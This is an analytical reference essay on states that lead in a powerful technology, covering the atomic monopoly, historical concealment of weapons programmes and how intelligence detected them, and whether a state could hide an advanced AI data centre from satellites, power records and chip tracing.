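# When one state leads in a powerful technology: concealment, catch-up by rivals and the attempt at global control

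## What is asymmetric development, and what decides how it ends?

Asymmetric development occurs when one state develops a technology while no rival is close to completing a comparable programme. The atomic bomb is the standard case. The United States built it during the Second World War in a secret programme, the Manhattan Project, and used it against Japan in August 1945. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. American officials disagreed, before and after 1945, about how long their country would be the only one with the weapon and what it could do in that time. People who work on artificial intelligence (AI) policy now ask similar questions about the most advanced AI systems.

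How asymmetric development ends depends mostly on how long the rival needs to catch up and how long the leader needs to turn its head start into an advantage.

### The main terms

The opposite of asymmetric development is parallel development, in which two or more states develop the same technology at about the same time. The Soviet Union and the United States, for example, sent their first men into space within a month of each other in the spring of 1961. The people involved may not know which situation they are in. A group of Manhattan Project scientists recalled in *The Franck Report* (1945) that they had lived in constant fear of a German bomb until the last day of the war in Europe, although German scientists had apparently made much less progress.

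A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's present level. Drawing even usually takes longer, because the leader keeps advancing. *The Franck Report* guessed that other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, but eight or ten to draw even if the United States kept working hard. By the definition used here, the lead was three or four years.

The monopoly window is the period between the leader's first working version and a rival's. For the atomic bomb it ran from the American test of July 1945 to the Soviet test of August 1949.

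The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A state would have one if it could disarm every nuclear rival at once, suffer no serious retaliation and then keep the rivals from rearming. That would be very hard to do. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that dominating the world may require far more than the ability to threaten it with destruction, and that a technology that would have been sufficient in the year 1000 might not be today.

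Definitions of decisive strategic advantage differ on whether a state must be willing to use it. Under Bostrom's definition, a state can have the means of domination and decline to use them. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* counts an advantage as decisive only if the actor has both the ability and the plausible political will to stop all others from developing stronger technology. By that definition, a germ that killed 99% of humanity and spared a chosen few might be decisive for a terrorist group but useless to a democracy. Bostrom's definition is more useful here because judging what a leader could do takes different evidence from judging what it would do.

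Global control means one authority, imposed or agreed, that can stop every other actor from developing the technology. Countries could agree to such an authority through a treaty that placed all advanced AI work in one international project and punished any country that started its own. Global control is narrower than what Bostrom calls a "singleton", a single decision-making agency able to solve all major global coordination problems.

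### A lead in technology and weapons in hand

A state that has learned to make a weapon does not yet have many of them. In April 1945, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wrote in *Atomic Fission Bombs* that a gun-type bomb, the simpler of two designs, should be ready about 1 August, and another of the same type only by the end of the year (Groves, 1945). The August bomb would be the first the United States had.

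*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an American study of international control from 1946, divided the atomic monopoly into three parts: stockpiles of material, plants for making the ingredients and the bombs, and a large group of people skilled in the work. The plants determine how fast the arsenal grows, and the skilled people determine how good the next design will be. Only finished weapons can be used immediately, so a state can be years ahead in skill and still have almost nothing to fight with.

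How much a small arsenal could have achieved is guesswork. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace, 2014), part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book, invited readers to discuss the question. One reader suggested that the United States might have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and quickly replacing the bombs it used. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a very large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942. Neither comment is a historian's finding, but the second suggests that a few bombs could have done terrible damage without deciding the outcome.

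The gap between technology and usable power is likely to be at least as wide for AI. Pimpale lists the reasons: a new weapon may need a lot of electricity and slow physical experiments, however clever its designer; armed forces have to integrate it with what they already own; and it may fail when first used in a real conflict. Even if the weapon works, the leading state still faces its rival's older weapons. Nuclear states deter one another because each expects the other to survive a first strike and retaliate. A state leading in AI would therefore have to destroy its rival's means of retaliation, prevent the rival's leaders from ordering it, or protect itself well enough that retaliation no longer mattered.

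A lead also has uses other than force. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, examines three ways AI affects the power of states: deterrence and the projection of force, the resources behind national power, and a state's ability to understand a changing situation and adapt to it. These may develop at different speeds. Better analysis of intelligence reports could plausibly arrive within months of a new model, while a larger industrial base would take years.

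### A simple timeline

A small calculation, made for this reference and not taken from a published model, helps distinguish these periods. All its numbers are invented.

The leader starts work in year 0 and has a working version in year T. The rival begins serious work in year D and then needs C years, so it finishes in year D + C. The monopoly window is the difference between the two finishing dates:

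window = D + C − T

The leader also needs U years from T to turn the technology into usable power, so it can exploit the window only if the window lasts longer than U.

Suppose the leader takes three years to develop the technology, and the rival starts two years after the leader and takes four. The window is 2 + 4 − 3 = 3 years. The table adds two variations and assumes in every case that the leader needs two and a half years to exploit the technology.

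| Case | T | D | C | Window | Time to spare if U = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 years | half a year |
| Espionage shortens the rival's work | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 years | none: half a year short |
| Secrecy delays the rival's start | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 years | a year and a half |

Concealment mainly affects D. Each year that the rival doesn't know it should hurry adds a year to the window. But if the leader displays the technology as soon as it works, the rival will start by year T at the latest, so the window can be no longer than C. The third row of the table shows a window of this maximum length. To extend it further, the leader would have to hide the finished technology too, and it could not use a secret weapon to frighten anyone into giving way.

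*The Franck Report* of June 1945 expected the nuclear arms race to be on in earnest by the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. If an agreement with other powers was out of reach, it argued, the United States had good reason to delay any demonstration, so that others would enter the race late, reluctantly and without knowing that such a weapon could work. It also gave the counter-argument that other nations might already have a fair idea of what the Americans were doing, in which case silence would gain no time and would damage trust.

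A rival can shorten C, and so catch up sooner, by spending more, copying what the leader has published, or stealing. Knowing that the technology is possible also helps, because the rival no longer has to fear that the whole effort is a dead end. The leader therefore has to hide both that the programme exists, since discovery brings D forward, and how it works, since that knowledge shortens C. It may lose one of these secrets without losing the other.

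The time the leader needs to put the technology to use, U, doesn't change the length of the window, but it determines whether the leader can benefit from it. If U were six months, the leader would have ample time in all three cases in the table. If it were five years, the leader would have paid for a monopoly that ended before it could be used, whichever case applied. A leader can shorten U by building factories and training crews before the technology is finished, but this risks revealing the programme.

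The leader also partly controls T, and secrecy may lengthen it if scientists cannot talk freely. Say that secrecy delays the rival by a year but slows the leader by six months. The window is then 3 + 4 − 3.5 = 3.5 years, so the leader loses half of the year it gained. If D + C is less than T, the rival finishes first despite starting later.

The sum is crude. It assumes a single rival, but if there are several, the window closes when the first of them finishes. It also assumes a clear finishing line, which suits a bomb test better than AI. Each AI model is somewhat better than the last, so T has to refer to a stated level of ability. In practice, the leader also has to guess both D and C.

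### Where the question comes from

The guessing began during the war. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* ("tube alloys" was the British code name for atomic work), rejected telling the world about the bomb with a view to international control, and agreed to keep the work in "the utmost secrecy". The physicist Niels Bohr had urged openness. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, he knew that the Soviets had been aware of the project since 1942 and was convinced that they would do all they could to catch up. If so, D had passed long before the first test, and secrecy could protect only C.

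According to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, suspected that Roosevelt wanted to keep the bomb between America and Britain and control the peace of the world. Bush warned Secretary of War Henry Stimson that this might drive the Soviets to extraordinary efforts to build their own. A policy meant to prolong the American lead could therefore shorten it. Bush and his colleague James Conant thought the Soviets could have a bomb in three or four years. They proposed freely exchanging scientific information under an international organisation with access to every atomic laboratory and plant.

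Others expected far more time. Groves thought the Soviet bomb was twenty years away, by the Department of Energy's account, and believed that the monopoly would bring a long-term military and diplomatic advantage. A committee of top officials that Stimson had formed to advise on the bomb met industrialists on 1 June 1945 and came away more convinced that the United States had a lead of three to ten years in production facilities, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A lead in production facilities is not a date for a first Soviet bomb, so these figures are not directly comparable, but the spread still mattered for policy. Twenty years would have left time for almost any plan to exploit the monopoly, while four made a strong case for bargaining early, when the United States still had something to offer. The Soviet test came in 1949, near the short end of the estimates.

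Stimson (1945) took his *Memorandum discussed with the President* to Harry Truman less than two weeks after Roosevelt's death. In it he wrote that no other nation could reach the American position for some years, but that it was practically certain the United States could not stay there alone indefinitely. He also looked beyond the Soviet Union to a time when a small nation, or even a group, might build an atomic weapon in secret and use it without warning.

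Bostrom took up the question again for AI in the fifth chapter of *Superintelligence*, which, in Grace's summary, asks whether a single AI project could get far enough ahead of the others to "dictate the future". The answer depends on the gap between first and second, which was a few months to a few years in past races, and on how fast AI improves once it nears human ability. Faster improvement turns the same lead in time into a larger lead in capability. Bostrom also asks whether states would notice one another's projects. He thought a very large project would be fairly easy to monitor, but a small one designed for secrecy from the start would be much harder. Authorities might also overlook a project if companies and academics resisted having their research seen as dangerous.

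Many people doubt that anyone could get so far ahead. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to Grace's guide, argued that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. The objection is much weaker when the leader is a large state. By the same rough calculation, a country with a quarter of the world's output would need to become only about three times as productive to match everyone else, and Christiano acknowledged that in wartime a technology may stay within one country or coalition. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* describes a broader form of the doubt, in which many projects advance gradually, trade with and steal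 from one another, and combine against the leader, but it concludes that a leader could still gain a decisive advantage. Much of the disagreement is about C and U, that is, how quickly knowledge leaks to rivals and whether a leader could act before it does.

### Terms from AI

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called model weights, that determine how it responds to a user's input. Training sets these weights by running the model on enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusting them to improve the results. Compute is the processing power needed to train a model and then to run it. Most of it is in data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised chips, with their own power and cooling supplies. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

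Stealing an AI model's weights gives the thief a finished model, whereas stealing the design of an atomic bomb still left a government with uranium to find and plants to build. Whoever copies the weights needs only enough compute to run the model. One theft can therefore bring C close to zero for that model, though not for the next one the leader trains.

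## How well have states hidden major weapons programmes?

States have often hidden how advanced a weapons programme was, but hiding its existence for long has been much harder, at least for the programmes that later came to light. Rivals usually suspected that a programme existed years before it produced its first weapon, but they were late to learn where the work was going on, how large it was or whether it had already succeeded.

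### The record

The times in the table are approximate. They run from the start of the hidden work until outsiders learned of it, unless the table gives another starting point.

| Programme | What the state hid | From whom, and for how long | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | A germ-weapons industry, banned by a treaty the state had signed | Western governments, about 15 years | An anthrax leak in 1979, then defectors in 1989 and 1992 |
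| Israel, Dimona | A reactor for making plutonium | The United States, over 5 years from the decision to seek a nuclear option | American intelligence, late in 1960 |
| South Africa | Six finished bombs | Foreign governments, about 10 years | Its own president, in 1993 |
| Argentina, Pilcaniyeu | A uranium enrichment plant | Foreign governments, about 5 years | Its own president, in 1983 |
| Iraq before 1991 | The size and methods of its nuclear programme | The United States and international inspectors, about 10 years | Inspections after the Gulf War |
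| Syria, al-Kibar | A reactor close to completion | The United States and inspectors, about 6 years | Photographs from inside the building, in 2007 |
| Iran, Natanz | A uranium enrichment plant | Inspectors, about 2 years | An Iranian opposition group, in 2002 |
| Iran, Fordow | A second enrichment plant, inside a mountain | Inspectors, about 3 years | Western intelligence, after which Iran declared it in 2009 |
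| United States, F-117 | An attack aircraft that radar could barely detect | The public and the Soviet Union, 7 years from first flight | The American government, in 1988 |

The Soviet biological weapons programme was the largest secret weapons programme in the table. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines while developing germs as weapons. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, and more than sixty people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials did not believe them, but some Western scientists found the story plausible. The dispute lasted until after the Soviet collapse, when a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson visited the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked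 in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The leak was evidence of only one site, and Western governments grasped the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the organisation, reached the United States in 1992.

The United States identified Israel's secret nuclear site at Dimona before Israel had a bomb, but after the time when the project would have been easiest to stop, so the case can be counted as either an intelligence success or a failure. The historians Avner Cohen and Bill Burr, quoted in the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, date the discovery to the last months of 1960. Israel had made its secret decision to pursue the project more than five years before that, had signed its nuclear agreement with France more than three years before, and had been digging for at least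 two years. Cohen and Burr call this a breakdown, and argue that earlier American pressure on the foreign suppliers, France and Norway, might have ended the project. *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, part of a 2005 National Academies study of monitoring, lists Dimona among the successes because the United States had established what the site was well before Israel had a bomb.

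Foreign governments knew of South Africa's nuclear ambitions by August 1977, when the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Carter that Soviet satellites had spotted a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites were soon photographing it too. In a memorandum from about July 1978, included in the Wilson Center's collection of declassified assessments, *Proliferation Watch* (2013), American analysts correctly judged that South Africa was trying to develop a bomb, but could not tell how far it had got. South Africa went on to build six bombs, began dismantling them in 1990 and publicly disclosed them in March 1993.

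Iraq's case is similar. On the second day of the air war in 1991, American defence officials claimed to have crippled a small nuclear programme. As RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016) recounts, later analysis found that the programme was much larger than they thought and less badly damaged. Inspectors discovered that Iraq had been enriching uranium with large electromagnets, a method from the Manhattan Project that Western experts regarded as obsolete. (Enrichment raises the share of the type of uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction.)

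Syria built its reactor in the open desert, inside a plain, box-shaped building. American satellites photographed it, but analysts became confident about its purpose only in 2007, after Israel had obtained pictures from inside. In Iran, evidence of secret enrichment work had been emerging gradually since 1995, seven years before an opposition group named the enrichment site at Natanz. Western services had been watching the Fordow enrichment plant for some time before Iran declared it.

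### What gives a programme away

Satellites are best at detecting large, distinctive plants that are already running. In a case the National Academies considered, a reactor making enough plutonium for about ten first-generation bombs a year gives off some 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, which infrared sensors can detect from space. In 1986 American analysts saw steam rising from a North Korean reactor's cooling tower, which confirmed that the reactor had started up.

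Uranium is easier to hide if a state enriches it in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the lighter uranium from the heavier. A plant that enriches enough uranium for the same number of bombs needs about 10,000 centrifuges, but these fit into roughly 10,000 square metres and draw about 300 kilowatts. Many ordinary commercial buildings are as big and use as much power.

The National Academies judged it practically impossible to hide plutonium production at a time when Syria was building a reactor at al-Kibar. A reactor produces no heat until it runs, and al-Kibar never ran, so for six years satellites could see only a building. Switching the reactor on would probably have exposed it, but a rival that wants to stop a reactor would much rather find it before then.

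Analysts may find the right building but misjudge what is happening in it. American intelligence identified China's enrichment plant at Lanzhou two years before the first Chinese test in 1964, but expected it to need another three years to start working. The bomb China tested contained uranium from Lanzhou.

People inside a programme can reveal much more. South Africa's weapons programme reportedly employed about 1,000 people over its lifetime, with no more than 300 at any one time, and the National Academies thought that even an experienced state would need several hundred. Any employee might talk, as the Israeli technician Mordechai Vanunu did about Dimona. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project passed on its outline and many technical details. Yet Biopreparat, which by most accounts had tens of thousands of employees, kept its main secret for about fifteen years in the Soviet Union,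 which controlled travel and punished disclosure severely.

Once inspectors reach the right site, environmental samples provide excellent evidence. Inspectors wipe walls or equipment with filter paper and analyse the particles, which can reveal whether someone has enriched uranium there, and to what level. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, found highly enriched uranium at an Iranian centrifuge plant this way. From a distance, detection depends greatly on the type of plant. Plants that extract plutonium from used fuel release krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is very hard to trap, and an IAEA study estimated that a sampler could detect even a small plant from over 100 kilometres downwind in stable weather. A centrifuge plant making one bomb's worth of uranium a year might release between a hundredth of a gram and one gram of uranium. A network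 of 26 sampling stations covering a million square kilometres would probably detect such a plant only if it were in a tiny fraction of that area.

Purchases and intercepted messages help narrow the search. A state that cannot make special metals, pumps or electronics at home has to buy them, and suppliers keep records. American officials knew by the mid-1970s that Pakistan was making a major effort to build a bomb, and found its secret enrichment plant at Kahuta early. But many parts have other uses, so a purchase can also mislead.

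None of these methods is much good at finding a bomb in storage. A weapon's radiation is easy to shield and carries about 100 metres at most, and a building the size of a house could hold hundreds of weapons. Inspectors can instead compare a state's production records with the stocks it declares. In an example from the National Academies, a state has 100 tons of bomb material, and inspectors can estimate the total to within two tons either way, with 95% confidence. They treat the declaration as suspicious if it is more than two tons below their estimate. A state that leaves out 0.4 tons has a 94% chance of escaping notice. If it leaves out two tons, the chance falls to 50%, because inspectors will then flag the declaration whenever they overestimate the total, which they are as likely to do as underestimate it.

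A state with a large declared stockpile of nuclear material can hide more than a state with a small one. The National Academies estimated that Russia and the United States could each conceal enough material for several hundred weapons from nuclear accounting, while Pakistan, Israel and India could each conceal enough for one or two at most. Even in South Africa, which opened its records and let inspectors interview its staff, the remaining uncertainty was nearly 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, roughly the amount the IAEA considers enough for a first bomb.

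### Secrecy and deception

States hide weapons programmes by withholding information and also by deception, which means giving rivals a false explanation for what they have already seen. RAND examined the nuclear programmes of Iraq and South Africa, and India's nuclear test of May 1998, which American officials first learned about from CNN. In each case, American officials had known that the state wanted nuclear weapons and might be able to build them, but they did not understand its motives or intentions, or how well the work was going. RAND attributes part of this to deception, which each state coordinated over years and carried out with thousands of people.

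Hiding weapons work inside civilian work is perhaps the most useful form of deception, because the buildings, staff and purchases all have an innocent explanation. Biopreparat did make medicines. India called the device it exploded in 1974 a "peaceful nuclear explosive". The cover can also be simpler. Israel at first described Dimona as a textile plant. A state could store finished weapons in a warehouse on an industrial estate and, if necessary, move them between sites in ordinary vans.

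Tunnels like those at Fordow hide what happens underground and protect it from bombs, but satellites can see the digging. Spreading a programme across many sites makes each one less conspicuous and limits the damage if a rival finds one, but it also means more journeys, more messages and more people who know something about it.

A state can even deceive visitors. American scientists inspected Israel's nuclear site at Dimona roughly once a year from 1961 to 1969, but the Israelis kept them out of most of the key areas. Argentina began its enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1978, and only about a dozen people in the country knew of the whole project. Alexander Bollfrass's *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* quotes a former Argentine official who said that an American attaché asked to see the site after satellites had photographed it. By the official's account, the Argentines staged a visit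 with everything camouflaged, and the attaché left without speaking to anyone and lost his post over this failure.

### How accurate has intelligence been?

Bollfrass compared American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina from the 1960s to the 1980s and found that a minority were clear overestimates. Analysts usually described existing capabilities correctly but were much worse at judging what a government intended to do with them, and more raw information about intentions did not reliably help. Earlier research on American forecasts, including Montgomery and Mount's *Misestimation*, had found that they tended to overestimate, with some underestimates. The two findings are compatible, since Bollfrass studied only two target countries, chosen because their intentions were ambiguous.

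American intelligence was too alarmed about India's nuclear programme in the mid-1960s and too calm about it by the early 1970s. In October 1964, days after China's first test, American analysts thought it more likely than not that India would decide to build nuclear weapons within a few years, and that it could have about a dozen by 1970. India's arsenal came some twenty years later than forecast. In 1969 British intelligence said it would give at least six months' warning of an Indian test, unless the test was a simple demonstration. In 1972 the Americans put the odds of a test in the next several years at roughly even, but then paid less attention. Neither country's services gave any warning before India's nuclear explosion in May 1974.

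This was partly because analysts in all three countries wrongly expected India to respect the conditions on which it had bought nuclear equipment, and so discounted plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. An American review later also found that each agency collecting intelligence had assumed that finding hard evidence was mainly another agency's job.

Closer contact with a programme didn't necessarily lead intelligence services to make bolder judgements. West Germany sold Argentina its first power reactor and understood the technology well, but its intelligence service made few predictions that could be proved wrong. In 1974 it estimated that Israel had had enough plutonium for four or five bombs after 1970, but in 1985 it still reported no proof of operational weapons.

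The best-known false alarm concerned Iraq in 2003. Iraq had been trying to buy aluminium tubes, and both the CIA's weapons centre and the Defense Intelligence Agency thought they were probably for uranium centrifuges. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, claimed the tubes were "only really suited" to a nuclear weapons programme. Experts at the Department of Energy, who knew enrichment technology best, thought the tubes better suited to conventional rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau also rejected the centrifuge explanation. The dissenters were right, and after the invasion search teams found no active nuclear weapons programme.

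The United States had the information it needed. Its specialists had interpreted it correctly, but their colleagues and political leaders preferred another interpretation. Iraq's conduct made the mistake easier because, as Bollfrass notes, it was deliberately vague about its weapons in order to deter Iran. Its earlier deception probably mattered too, since a government with a history of hiding weapons finds it hard to prove that it has stopped. American analysts had also underestimated Iraq before 1991 and had reason to fear doing so again.

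False alarms can do as much harm as undetected programmes. The late discovery of Dimona gave Israel time to establish its nuclear programme, while the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction helped to start a war. The fear of a German bomb during the Second World War, which helped to drive the Manhattan Project, was also largely a false alarm.

### The programmes nobody found

The National Academies wrote that "in every known case" American intelligence had noticed a nuclear weapons effort relatively early and well before it produced a device. But the known cases leave out any programme that a state quietly abandoned and no rival ever noticed. The detection rate among known cases is therefore probably higher than the true rate, and nobody can calculate by how much.

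A fairer test would cover only programmes that states revealed by choice, and would measure what foreign intelligence services knew beforehand. South Africa and Argentina come close to meeting that condition. Foreign services knew about South Africa's programme but not about its finished bombs. None of the pre-announcement assessments that Bollfrass found mentions Argentina's enrichment plant, although the CIA claimed in 1985 to have known of it since 1981. Two cases are far too few to give a rate, but they suggest that a single plant or a small number of weapons is easier to hide than an entire national programme.

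Counts of false alarms are also incomplete, because no one can call a suspicion false until someone has checked it. In September 1979 an American satellite detected a flash over the South Atlantic that may have been a nuclear test by Israel, South Africa or both together. Investigators never publicly settled what it was, so it can't be counted as either a secret test that intelligence detected or a false alarm.

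Intelligence services also keep quiet about their successes to protect their sources, so a state can never be certain that its secret programme is still secret. The leader may keep working to conceal its programme long after D, the date in the previous section's timeline when its rival started serious work.

### When does it pay to hide a weapon, and when to show it?

Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020), describe how a state with a secret capability must choose between revealing it for political advantage in peacetime and hiding it to protect its value in war. Hiding a weapon makes sense if the enemy could easily counter it once they knew about it, but a weapon meant to deter has to be visible. Green and Long expect states to reveal more when they have or could develop another way to do the same job, and when the rival would struggle to respond.

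Green and Long's *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) describes how the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s, and kept quiet about it in case the Soviets made the submarines harder to hear. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets made their submarines quieter, and the United States took years to recover some of the ability. The paper also describes a disclosure in 1983, when the Reagan administration published intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying about shooting down a Korean airliner. This carried less risk because the United States had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defence forces would have found it slow and expensive to change their whole communications system.

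A government can't always benefit from a weapon just by announcing it, because rivals may think it is bluffing. Demonstrating the weapon, however, may reveal how to defeat it. Green and Long suggest that the state show what the weapon can do while disguising how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a navy could prove it can hit ships from hundreds of miles away without disclosing the missile's technical details. He also points out that forces may use a very secret weapon badly because they have had little realistic practice with it.

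American stealth aircraft have shapes and coatings that send very little of a radar signal back to its source. The Pentagon's research agency and the Air Force began the programme in 1974, and the Soviets learned of it within a year by reading the American trade press, according to Westwick's *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies* (2021). The Pentagon raised the work to its highest level of secrecy in 1976. In 1980 Harold Brown, the defence secretary, announced that stealth technology existed. The F-117 first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983, but the government did not disclose it until November 1988, the same month it showed the B-2 stealth bomber to the public.

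Most of this fits Green and Long's reasoning. The Soviet Union had built an enormous air defence system around radar and could not replace it quickly, so the United States risked little by revealing that stealth worked. It kept secret the shapes and materials, which might have helped Soviet engineers find a counter. It also allegedly fed them false technical information. In 1988 the CIA concluded that the Soviets knew enough about stealth to anticipate the threat, but it had no evidence that they had a system to counter it. More than two years after the disclosure, F-117s attacked Baghdad through a dense radar network, and Iraq shot none of them down during the Gulf War.

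The F-117's five years of secret service are harder to explain. If the Soviets could not counter the aircraft, showing it sooner might have strengthened deterrence. The 1980 announcement of stealth may already have deterred them enough. Brown said at the time that "the potential already has the effect", meaning that the Soviets had to worry about stealth whether or not they had seen the aircraft.

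Secrecy can make a leading state's weapons more expensive to develop, but it does not always lengthen development. According to Westwick, security added perhaps 15% to the cost of the B-2 and put a barrier between the designers and the factory floor. It also kept auditors and politicians away, and Lockheed built the F-117 in only 31 months.

Military strategy may not have determined the dates of disclosure. Brown made his announcement in an election year, when President Carter's opponents were attacking him for cancelling another bomber, the B-1. By the mid-1980s Congress was questioning the rising cost of the B-2. Mahnken (2021), in *Selective Disclosure*, presents the unveiling of both aircraft as part of a long effort to make the Soviet Union spend money on defence, but he also acknowledges that governments sometimes hide or reveal weapons simply out of bureaucratic routine.

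Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* (2020), the longer study on which he based that article, cites a claim by Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary, that the American ability to penetrate Soviet airspace had forced the Soviets to spend the equivalent of over $120 billion on air defence. Weinberger said this in January 1987, almost two years before the public saw either aircraft, so the figure cannot measure the disclosure's effect.

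## Could a state hide an advanced AI programme today?

A state with a secret AI programme has to hide both its computers and what the models running on them can do. The computers are harder to hide, because the biggest AI data centres use as much electricity as a power station produces and satellites can photograph them while they are still being built. A model has no outward appearance, so rivals can know exactly where a data centre is and still not know what its owner has trained there.

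Much of the research on hidden computers comes from people who favour a treaty limiting AI and want to know whether a signatory could cheat. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), for example, lists 28 ways of checking that states are keeping to limits on AI research, including a group aimed at covert projects. Any intelligence service could already use some of the methods in this literature, while others, such as inspections and cameras inside data centres, would need a treaty first.

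### How outsiders find a data centre

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a data centre needs cooling equipment on its roof or beside the building. This equipment is more conspicuous at larger sites. Analysts measure a site's size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100, a widely used AI chip from the American company Nvidia.

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). It needs rows of tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, but the computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. That much cooling is unusual for a small building. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. An analyst who sees a row of towers beside a small building therefore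 has good reason to look more closely.

Smaller sites lack this distinguishing mark. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, long boxes also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Electricity records offer another way to search, because a data centre draws about the same amount of power around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, telephone exchanges, cold stores and some factories also draw steady power. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, a few of them as large as 500 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses Chinese sites. Most of these data centres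 had nothing to do with AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that more than 80% of data-centre power goes to other work.

So investigators can use steady electricity loads to list candidate sites, but they need other evidence to narrow the list. They also need the utilities' records. A foreign government is unlikely to hand these over for a secret site, and it could avoid creating any by generating the power on site.

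Investigators can also use sales records to trace AI chips from manufacturers to buyers, because only a few companies can make advanced chips or the parts for them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory used with them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming owners. The rest belong to small companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that more work would identify many of these too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for.

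An observer can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15% of the 20.2 million chips, although it was looking just for very large sites. Ownership is also weak evidence when the owners are based in the state that is hiding the programme, because its government could use chips that a domestic company had bought openly.

Sales records can miss a large share of a country's chips when chips are smuggled. The United States restricts exports of its best AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing capacity. The methods were simple. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, describes resellers who used foreign shell companies and labelled shipments as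 tea or toys. In August 2025 the press reported that American authorities had hidden tracking devices in some server shipments (SiliconANGLE, *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments*, 2025).

Public records show only a little of this trade. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government documents and Asian trade data. It found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought for $1.7 million, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. At the price the universities and institutes paid, the purchases and shipments together come to around 500 chips. Many smuggled chips, however, probably went to ordinary companies that wanted to avoid the export rules but had no particular reason to hide their data centres.

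People can reveal some of what other detection methods miss. A data centre needs builders, electricians and equipment suppliers, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking suppliers' public statements and private documents for signs of an undeclared site. Officials also disclose secrets. In May 2026 current and former American officials told reporters about a secret request, approved by the White House, for $9 billion to buy AI chips for the country's spy agencies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026). A smaller site employs fewer people and buys less, so investigators have fewer such leads.

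### How large a site could stay hidden?

The table combines the figures for cooling and power. It assumes that nobody has tried to disguise the site.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite could see | Chance of recognising the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A container with ordinary air conditioning | Almost none |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Poor |
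| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers beside a small building | Good |
| 100,000 | 100 to 150 MW | A very large cooling plant | Very good |

The detection threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 10 megawatts, rests on one small open study. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier that finds data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. The largest of those four used only 3.2 megawatts, so the test didn't cover sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that the true threshold may be lower. They write that the study shows a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents can be detected, but not how small a site more effort could reveal, and that intelligence agencies may have better, unpublished methods.

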